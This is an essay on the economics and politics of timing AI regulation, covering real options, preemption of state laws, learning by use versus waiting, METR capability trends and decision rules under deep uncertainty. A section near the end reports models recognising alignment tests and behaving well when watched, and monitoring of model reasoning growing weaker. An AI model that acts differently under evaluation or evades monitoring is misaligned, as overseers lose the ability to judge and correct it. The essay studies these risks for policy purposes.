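Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also uses options theory, but to argue for leaving AI alone. In finance, a company's freedom to postpone an investment is called a "real option". Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators have the same kind of option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. In his view, an assessment of a new rule should therefore count the flexibility that the regulator loses by adopting it.

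Rinehart accepts that technology moves faster than law, but he thinks waiting is often better than hurrying to catch up. He also admits that the regulator's flexibility burdens companies by creating legal uncertainty for them. That is one reason large technology firms ask for a single federal law. He thinks badly designed state laws could still leave everyone worse off.

This is the part of Pindyck's example in which adopting a worthwhile policy too soon wastes money. The permanent harm that may occur during the delay gets much less attention. Rinehart replies to those who think the risks are too high to wait by pointing to governments' existing powers. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also mentions consumer protection law, product recalls and past algorithmic discrimination cases.

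Those powers fit some harms much better than others. A regulator can order a recall of faulty cars because owners can bring them back, but a recall of published weights would achieve little. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock see a gap in existing law here, because they think it would probably have been legal to release a model with similar abilities to the public without warning, although the release might have done serious harm.

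Rinehart says that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Whether or not that is true, it is an argument for preparation, because preparation provides the testers and model access that detection requires.

Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest against detailed rules and early restraint. It is much weaker against a bill that creates a testing office or requires companies to report serious incidents, because such a bill leaves the main decision open and helps the government make it later. Rinehart could reply that reporting requirements tend to grow, or that existing agencies can already collect the information. Those objections are reasons to examine a particular bill closely, but the value of waiting doesn't determine whether they are right.

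### How reversible AI rules have been

Pindyck defends his assumption of permanent policies on political grounds. He says it is difficult in practice to adopt a new policy or change an existing one, although a government could in theory introduce a carbon tax and adjust it every few years as it learned more. Winter and Bullock also expect regulation to be hard to change, and they support this with two examples from AI law.

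One is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that changing it would have required a new bill.

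The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody knows how quickly the legislature would have corrected the bill's threshold. Earlier drafts left more of the definition to a regulator, who could have updated it. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups. A rule that is easy to change leaves companies less certain about what they will have to do. It also gives unelected officials more power, but Winter and Bullock think the flexibility is worth this, within limits.

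Their other example is the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials amend its annexes and procedures but not its central definitions. Some of its duties apply to particular models rather than to the companies that make them, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Officials cannot solve that problem by switching to rules about companies, because the choice to regulate models is written into the Act.

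The Act's timetable has been easier to reopen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The new date would be August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change, but the Commission proposed it before the duties had begun to apply, which suggests that even a large statute is less fixed than it looks. Companies that had already spent money on complying would not get it back.

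Measures that rest on a president's authority can disappear much faster, as the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule did. That is reassuring to anyone who fears permanent overregulation, but it is a problem for preparation, because a testing programme that takes years to build is of little use if a new government can close it in a week.

American states have also changed course. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reports that after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad early bills, state lawmakers returned with narrower ones. The veto of SB 1047 left California able to regulate, as Rinehart's argument implies, and the state later passed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish information. But the governors objected chiefly to the burden on industry, so they were not simply waiting to learn more about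 the risks.

On this evidence, dates and executive measures in AI policy have been fairly easy to change, while definitions and thresholds in statutes are harder to change. A legislature that wants to keep its options open can therefore let an agency revise the details that are uncertain.

### Preempting state laws

Deregulation can also be hard to reverse. The US Congress can override state laws with a national rule, a power called preemption. If Congress forbids states to regulate AI, they lose that option for as long as the ban lasts, and repealing it takes another act of Congress.

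Supporters reasonably complain that under the alternative, companies may have to comply with dozens of different state laws, and that some of the duties would be better placed at national level. Winter and Bullock accept state transparency laws as a decent substitute for a federal one, provided the states harmonise them. They want the federal government to collect the more sensitive reports, because states generally cannot process them securely.

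Some supporters also promise large savings. S&P Global (2025) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group with an interest in the outcome, that a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. The savings would come from cheaper procurement and from taxes on an AI-driven productivity boom. The estimate depends on a growth forecast for a decade in which, on Winter and Bullock's first premise, transformative AI may arrive.

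Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws without doing so. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That December, Republicans dropped a ten-year block on such laws from the annual defence bill, partly because some of their own members objected (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). President Trump issued an executive order on a national AI policy that month. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states will still require a compromise between the parties.

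The 2026 proposals differ in what would replace state law. In March, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). This combination is unattractive for keeping options open because it would take powers away from the states without creating a new institution to use them.

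A draft of the Great American AI Act followed in June, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A three-year preemption is much easier to reverse than a ten-year one, but three years is still a long time in AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could have displaced three state laws governing developers of the most advanced models.

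The order of events matters as much as the length of the ban. The draft relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Preemption could take effect much sooner. This is the problem of lead time again, except that here the government might dismantle working state laws before the federal system could replace them.

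Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Department of Commerce. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments and had narrowed the preemption, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill to committee, where it was still pending according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

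By early December 2026 there was still no federal standard, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now more likely.

Preemption need not reduce a country's options overall. A federal office with auditors, incident reports and the power to block a release could do things that no state can do alone. The danger is that the country gives up its state laws before such an office is in place, or without getting one at all. A legislature could avoid much of this danger by delaying preemption until the federal office can do its work.

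### Would the principle condemn every large change?

Large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones, so a principle of avoiding irreversible change would seem to require delaying almost anything important, including much moral and material progress. Matthew Barnett makes this kind of objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He says he can find no historical precedent that clearly vindicates the advice to be more cautious before events with enormous consequences. He asks whether humanity would be better off in the long run if Britain had industrialised much more slowly and under extensive controls, and he sees no reason to think so.

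Barnett also denies that caution is a neutral starting point, because making a whole society cautious usually means restricting what people may build or try, which has downsides of its own. He thinks whether a particular delay is justified depends on how much risk it would remove and what people would lose in the meantime.

The objection works against a blanket rule, but the theory of option value contains none. In Pindyck's example, permanent damage is one amount to weigh against others, and the others are often larger. The theory also requires that someone could learn something useful during the delay and act on it. A British government in 1780 probably could not have done either. People learned much of what they later knew about factories and coal smoke by living with them, and the state had few inspectors or statistics to help it respond.

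The good outcome of industrialisation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a gamble can turn out well and still have been unwise given what people knew at the time. There have been very few changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the absence of a clear success for caution is little evidence either way.

Barnett is right that someone who wants to slow AI has to show what the delay would achieve, and cannot rely on irreversibility alone. But his complaint about coercion applies mainly to restraint. A government can hire people to test AI models without stopping anyone from building them. Similarly, a few competent inspectors could have taken notes in British factories without much changing how the owners ran them.

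## Whether the needed knowledge will arrive in time

The option value of early action on AI depends on knowledge arriving in time, which Winter and Bullock's premises do not guarantee. Similarly, notes on early factories would have helped a British government only if it had read them while it could still influence how factories spread.

### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which is close to radical optionality.

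*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes how cars and nuclear reactors both fit the pattern. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch to electric ones in large numbers. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But light-water reactors went into nuclear submarines, private companies built on that experience, and the other designs fell behind.

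The pattern has exceptions. Governments forced a switch away from leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, although the substitutes cost more at the time. These late corrections worked, probably because the substitutes could do much the same job in much the same machines, but they came after considerable damage to people's health and the atmosphere.

The International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evidence dilemma". In the latest edition, from February 2026, the panel observes that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The panel thus also worries about policy becoming entrenched,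 whereas Collingridge worried mainly about technology.

Both dilemmas rest on the assumption that knowledge comes late, but they leave open how late it comes and what a government could do to get it sooner. The answers depend on where the knowledge comes from.

### Why the source of knowledge matters

Learning by waiting means that information arrives as time passes, whatever anyone does with the technology. For example, researchers studying how an existing model works can learn more with another year of study, even if nobody trains a larger model. Learning by doing means that information arrives only when people develop the technology further or use it more. For example, nobody can find out how a generation of students will study with AI until students have it.

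Restraint gives people time to learn what they need to know about AI only if they can learn it without developing and using AI further. Otherwise, restraint delays the knowledge along with the harm, and a government that holds AI back for five years may end up with the same questions it started with.

Whether a government can still obtain a given piece of evidence depends on what it restricts. If it bans the release of new models but lets companies train and test them, it can still learn what larger models can do. If it bans the training of larger models, researchers get more time to study existing ones, but the government learns nothing directly about abilities that appear only at a larger scale.

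### When time does the teaching

The best-known economic argument for adopting a transformative technology slowly assumes that people learn by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become by then, and some of these sectors cannot switch back.

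Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. Each year without one is mildly good news, so the odds of disaster (the chance that it will happen divided by the chance that it won't) shrink at a steady rate:

odds after t years = initial odds × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05 per year. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of that chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

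The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and speeding up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and that damage in an affected sector would be one to five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

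Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage it can do also grows faster, and so much of its benefit lies in the future that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. Adoption of the faster-growing technology does start sooner, after about 9 years under the paper's formula compared with about 18, but then proceeds more slowly. This result depends on damage being large and growing with capability. If a disaster did little damage compared with the technology's benefits, faster growth could be a reason to adopt sooner.

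In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes that vary by sector, which require very detailed information, and a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a later date. The simpler rule restrains adoption only in those sectors, so a government might allow AI for translation long before allowing it for controlling power grids.

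The 40- and 60-year figures depend on a disaster that would typically take two decades to become apparent, and on growth rates far below what most people would expect of a second industrial revolution, so they are not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their parameter values are hugely uncertain. They also acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

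The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. The assumption has a large effect on the model's advice, because a planner who learns just as much without using the technology has little to lose by waiting.

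### When use does the teaching

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. His model has two periods, and AI is either harmless or so harmful that nobody should use it. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. He uses the term "lab learning" for the case where evidence arrives without adoption.

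An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether learning comes from use or from time. Using AI everywhere for one period gains society 10 if AI is harmless and loses it 20 if AI is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 35 per cent. Full use therefore loses an average of 0.5 per period, so a government that could learn nothing would choose not to use AI. If learning comes from use, full use is certain to reveal any harm, and half-scale use has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. If learning comes from time, the government will know by the second period whether AI is harmful, however much it is used in the first. The table gives the total expected gain over both periods, assuming the government chooses well in the second.

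| Use in the first period | Learning by doing, use reversible | Learning by doing, use permanent | Learning by waiting, use permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the government can undo adoption and learns only from use, it should adopt AI everywhere at once, accepting a small expected loss in the first period to find out whether a large gain is available. If adoption is permanent, a limited trial is better than either full use or none. The government should hold AI back entirely only if it will learn whether the gain is available as time passes, even without using AI.

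Gans finds the same pattern in general. When people learn by doing, the prospect of learning favours speeding up if adoption can be reversed. If adoption is permanent, that prospect makes an optimist more cautious and can make a pessimist more willing to try the technology. When people learn in the lab, the prospect of learning never favours speeding up, and it favours delay only for an optimist who could not reverse adoption.

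The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Lab tests work well when what is tested behaves the same way outside the lab, which is why regulators screen drugs and building materials in advance. They work less well when harm depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems innocuous in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is closer to a drug trial, and nobody should want to learn about that kind of harm by releasing the model.

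Gans's optimism about learning from use therefore has limits that are easy to miss in his model. In the model's reversible case, society suffers the harm for one period, notices it and stops using the technology. This reasonably describes a bad hiring algorithm, but not a catastrophe that does most of its damage in the first period or an AI model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

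He also thinks the Collingridge dilemma could arise within AI, because by the time harms appear, one way of building AI may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is impractical. He recommends funding neglected designs in the meantime, an inexpensive form of preparation, so that a government that learns bad news has an alternative. But his other paper complicates this advice, because it can sometimes be better to put more research into the leading technology until its benefits exceed its harms.

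### A limit on speed

People learn about AI both by scaling it up and by observing it over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Greater scale and the passage of time both reveal more about whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The two kinds of information can depend on each other, because a side effect may become visible only after the technology has been widely used for some time.

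The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know what else the company knows or will find out. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or because others bear much of the harm. The regulator looks for the policy that turns out least badly under the most unfavourable assumptions about the company's information and motives.

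Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that a speed limit does this. The regulator works out how quickly she would scale the technology if she ran it herself with only her own information. She makes that path the upper limit, lets the company choose freely below it, and adjusts the limit as new evidence comes in.

The proof starts with the case in which the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better than her own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path would give. The next step shows that, under the ceiling, she never does worse when the company knows more. Because the company likes risk more than society does, any news bad enough to keep it below the ceiling would also have made the regulator want to slow down. The company's caution therefore benefits society, and it keeps open the option of stopping at a lower level later. If the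 company has no such news, it goes up to the ceiling, as the regulator would have.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her policy. A government may announce a rule and then find, once a company has reached a certain point, that a different rule would suit the government better. Companies that expect this have a reason to manoeuvre. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when technology advances in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace along the way. It therefore works without a binding promise, which is useful for AI because few legislatures can bind their successors.

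An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why a hard quota can be safer than a tax. It describes a danger called weak optimism, in which each step without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to take the next one, although a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. A simple tax on research does not reliably prevent this, and the worst-case losses have no limit. A hard quota does prevent it, and can rise as the regulator grows more confident. But the quota should respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, so its quality depends on her expertise.

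These results support restraint more directly than anything in Winter and Bullock's essay, but they do not show that governments should slow AI today. The ceiling could lie well above what companies are doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the ceiling should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Their regulator is also deeply uncertain about the company but starts with a definite probability that the technology is harmful. For AI, that probability is one of the things people cannot agree on.

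In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo also write that, in hindsight, this "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. They are surely right on the second point, since much of what governments now know about advanced models comes from models that a lasting pause would have prevented.

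A quiet period is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe technology would have caused visible harm by now, and a danger that begins at a higher level of capability would not have shown yet. Weak optimism also builds up when people infer safety from the absence of disaster. A supporter of the letter could add that its signatories wanted the six-month pause for writing shared safety protocols as well as for learning. An extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this. In it, society can gradually make a harmful technology safe through research or new institutions, and slower scaling also gives it more time to do this. A speed limit can thus make up for a long lead time, even if nobody learns anything new while it is in force.

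### Paying to learn

A decision-maker can also pay to gain knowledge without committing to the technology. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, wait until the next period, or pay for a pilot project that earns nothing but makes the company better at using AI. After waiting or piloting, the company sees how good AI has become and deploys it only if doing so is profitable. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and he chose the model's numbers for illustration.

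The benefit of deploying early depends on how much of AI's later improvement an early system can absorb. In one of his examples, immediate deployment is worth −0.098 if the system absorbs only a fifth of that improvement, compared with 0.014 for waiting and 0.117 for the pilot. If the system absorbs four-fifths, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds adds more value to the later decision than running the pilot loses. In the example, running the pilot loses 0.12 and the skill adds about 0.22. The pilot loses its advantage if the skill does not carry over to later models, so an impressive demonstration on today's system may add nothing to the later decision.

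In Tewari's model, as in Pindyck's pollution example, more uncertainty around the same average makes waiting more valuable. It also makes the pilot more valuable, but whether the pilot is better than waiting still depends on what the company learns from it.

The model applies fairly well to governments. Passing detailed rules now resembles deployment, and a law that officials can update resembles a system that absorbs later improvements. A testing office resembles the pilot, since its staff learn to judge AI models before the legislature decides what to require of them. Tewari's test is useful for judging such an office. Staff who learn how to get access to unfamiliar models and investigate them have skills that will outlast any particular model, while a large set of exam questions for this year's chatbots probably won't stay useful for as long.

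The comparison may even understate the case for preparation. Tewari's company can wait and still deploy next period, but a government that needs a long lead time may not be able to act at all if it waits.

### How fast AI is moving

In all these models, a period is long enough for someone to observe, think and decide. AI may advance too quickly for that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

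With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year. Suppose that a danger appears when models reach a certain horizon, and that the first clear warning comes when their horizon is a tenth as long. A government would then have about a year between the warning and the danger. If the horizon doubled once a year, the government would have more than three years. An agency that takes five years to build would be too late at either rate, but a law that takes two years to pass would be in time only at the slower rate.

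Evidence also goes out of date faster. If officials take six months to test a model and publish their findings, the newest models by then have about three times the horizon of the model they tested. A government can learn more every year and still fall further behind, because it has to make decisions about newer systems than the ones it has studied.

The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons are much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that amounts to about four months of progress, so it matters less for a government planning ahead than it may sound.

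It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put OpenAI's horizon about a year and a half behind the trend if both grew equally fast, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. If he is right, governments have more time than the trend suggests, though how much more is unclear.

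Fast progress also has a benefit, because using AI reveals some harms sooner. Flaws in a popular coding tool can surface within days. But other harms take years to appear, however quickly the technology improves. An office discovers that it has lost the skills to work without AI only after experienced staff have left, and a student's education still takes as long as it did before. The faster AI progresses, the more committed to it society will be by the time these slower harms are known.

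AI could also help produce the evidence faster, but so far it seems to be better at building AI than at evaluating it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Meanwhile, human testing is becoming more expensive. Setting a human benchmark for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each, takes more than 3,200 hours of specialist work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that this could easily cost over a million dollars. Governments could readily afford that, but shortening the work would be harder than increasing the budget.

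### Who gets to know

Much of the learning by doing takes place inside companies. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He reports that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

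This number is among the most important for a government trying to judge how much time it has, but the public cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

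So a government may lack knowledge it needs even though someone else already has it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company knows more than the regulator in this way. Neither restraint nor patience would change that, but preparation could, by giving officials a right to see the evidence and the means to interpret it.

### When models recognise a test

Testing before release is the closest thing AI has to lab learning, and it depends on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. That assumption is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports results from its pre-release tests of models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model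 behaves as its developers intend.

When a model's reasoning includes the possibility that it is being tested, its behaviour will not necessarily improve, but testers can no longer easily tell whether it would behave as well unobserved. Gans's lab-learning formula shows how this weakens the evidence. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 20 per cent before testing. If the test would expose four out of five dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If it would expose only one in five, because the others behave well whenever they seem to be under test, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17 per cent. An official who doesn't know how good the test is therefore cannot tell how much she has learned from a clean result.

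Faster progress shortens the time between a warning and a danger, and models that detect when they are being tested can delay the warning or prevent it. More time helps only if researchers use it to improve the tests. Running a test that models can detect for another six months would mostly produce more results with no sign of danger.

If governments learn less from tests before release, they have to rely more on what they learn from use, and the same institute reports problems with that source too. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. After an incident, investigators rely on similar records to work out what happened.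 Without them, a government could fail to learn what went wrong even after harm has occurred.

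## Deciding when probabilities are unknown

A government that gets its evidence late, or cannot tell what the evidence means, may have to act without knowing how likely the danger is. The worked examples so far assumed a probability, such as a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can justify one probability over the others, and economists disagree about how a careful person should then act.

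### What makes uncertainty deep

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where they do not (as in launching an entirely new kind of product). Wagner and Zeckhauser, who write about climate change, add a third category, ignorance, where people cannot identify the possible outcomes. Deep uncertainty covers both uncertainty and ignorance.

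Planners often use a 2003 definition of deep uncertainty by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. The last item is about values rather than facts, so it helps to treat it separately as moral uncertainty or moral disagreement.

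*Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) gives a climate example of such a disagreement. William Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at around $20 or less, while Nicholas Stern put it above $200, largely because they gave different weight to the future. Better climate data would not have settled that. Two people could also agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about how many years of delay in medical progress they would accept to lower the risk of extinction.

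Disagreement among experts is a sign of deep uncertainty only when nobody has an accepted way to weight the experts. Opinion polls disagree before every election, but analysts can weight them by past accuracy and combine them into a forecast that is better than any one poll. Climate scientists have published many estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and Heal and Millner plot twenty of them. Averaging these estimates is harder to justify, because the models behind them share data and equations and so are not independent.

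A long tradition in decision theory holds that unknown probabilities should not change how people choose. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had a single probability for every event. The main condition is the sure-thing principle. Suppose you can choose a trip to Paris or London as your prize if a horse wins, and you get a trip to Rome if it loses. If you would choose Paris, you should still choose it when the prize for losing changes to a trip to Los Angeles.

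Many people break Savage's conditions. In an experiment Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which on Savage's theory means that they consider red and black equally likely in both. Yet many would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. Howard Raiffa objected that tossing a coin to choose the colour gives anyone an even chance of matching the ball, whatever the urn contains.

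Heal and Millner accept Raiffa's argument for urns but think it relies on the symmetry between the colours. There is no such symmetry to suggest a probability of war in the South China Sea in 2050, or of losing control of AI. They would rather give up the sure-thing principle than pretend to know these probabilities. The drawback is that people who avoid ambiguity may, in some sequences of decisions, no longer want to carry out their earlier plan. This matters for a government that intends to wait now and intervene later.

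### Which questions about AI qualify

Some questions about AI, such as how fast METR's time horizons will grow, are fairly close to ordinary risk. A forecaster can extend the trend by a year, give a margin of error and soon check the forecast against new models.

The effects on society are much harder to forecast. Heal and Millner point to a similar contrast in climate research. Scientists can test climate models against records that go back hundreds of thousands of years, but modern economies are at most a few hundred years old and have developed in a stable climate. Growth models have also explained the past better than they have predicted the future. With AI, even the technical record covers only a few years, and the effects on work, politics and war depend on choices people have not yet made.

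The likelihood of catastrophe is the clearest example of deep uncertainty. Nobody can estimate it from past cases, and well-informed people give figures from below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. They also disagree about the mechanism. Some expect very capable systems to resist correction, while others expect them to remain tools.

Many questions combine the two kinds of uncertainty. To judge the danger that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, testers can measure how much a model helps with particular steps. They know much less about how many people would try, or how often those people would fail for other reasons. Splitting the question this way shows which parts a testing office could turn into something like ordinary risk.

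### Choosing without a probability

The invented example about preparation shows how much the choice of rule matters. In the table below, regret is a policy's loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have given in the same circumstances. The last row shows what happens to preparation if late action works poorly.

| Policy | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is dangerous | Largest regret | Expected loss at a 20% chance of danger |
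|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Restraint now | 30 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Preparation | 5 | 25 | 5 | 9 |
| Preparation, if late action works poorly | 5 | 65 | 45 | 17 |

A government following the worst-case rule picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. If late action works well, that policy is preparation, which loses at most 25. A government following the minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is again preparation, with a regret of at most 5. Preparation also has the lowest expected loss at a probability of 20 per cent, so people who favour different rules can still agree on it.

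That agreement disappears if late action works poorly. Suppose that by the time the government acts, it can prevent only half as much harm as early restraint would have. Preparation then loses 65 if AI is dangerous. Restraint is now best under both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, but preparation still has the lowest expected loss if the chance of danger is 20 per cent, or anywhere between 12.5 and about 36 per cent.

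The two rules that ignore probabilities also differ. Under the worst-case rule, preparation remains the best policy only if late action prevents at least about 94 per cent as much harm as early restraint would. Under minimax regret, about 69 per cent is enough. The most a government should pay for fully effective preparation is 10 under the worst-case rule and 30 under minimax regret, compared with 16 for a government that minimises expected loss at a 20 per cent chance of danger.

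Both rules have well-known defects. The worst-case rule gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one. Minimax regret can depend on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose that late action works poorly and someone proposes speeding AI up, which would gain 20 if AI is benign and lose 200 if it is dangerous. The proposal's largest regret is 180, so the government rejects it. But its possible gain raises restraint's largest regret to 50, while preparation's stays at 45. The rejected proposal therefore changes the best policy under this rule from restraint to preparation.

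Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a less extreme rule in 1989 for what economists call ambiguity, where a decision-maker has a set of credible probability distributions instead of a single one. She finds each policy's highest expected loss across that set and chooses the policy for which it is lowest. In the version with poor late action, if a government puts the chance of danger between 10 and 30 per cent, it should choose preparation, whose expected loss is at most 23, compared with 29 for restraint. If the range is 5 to 50 per cent, the maximum is 35 for preparation and 29.5 for restraint, so it should choose restraint. People who cannot agree on a single probability therefore still have to agree on which probabilities are credible.

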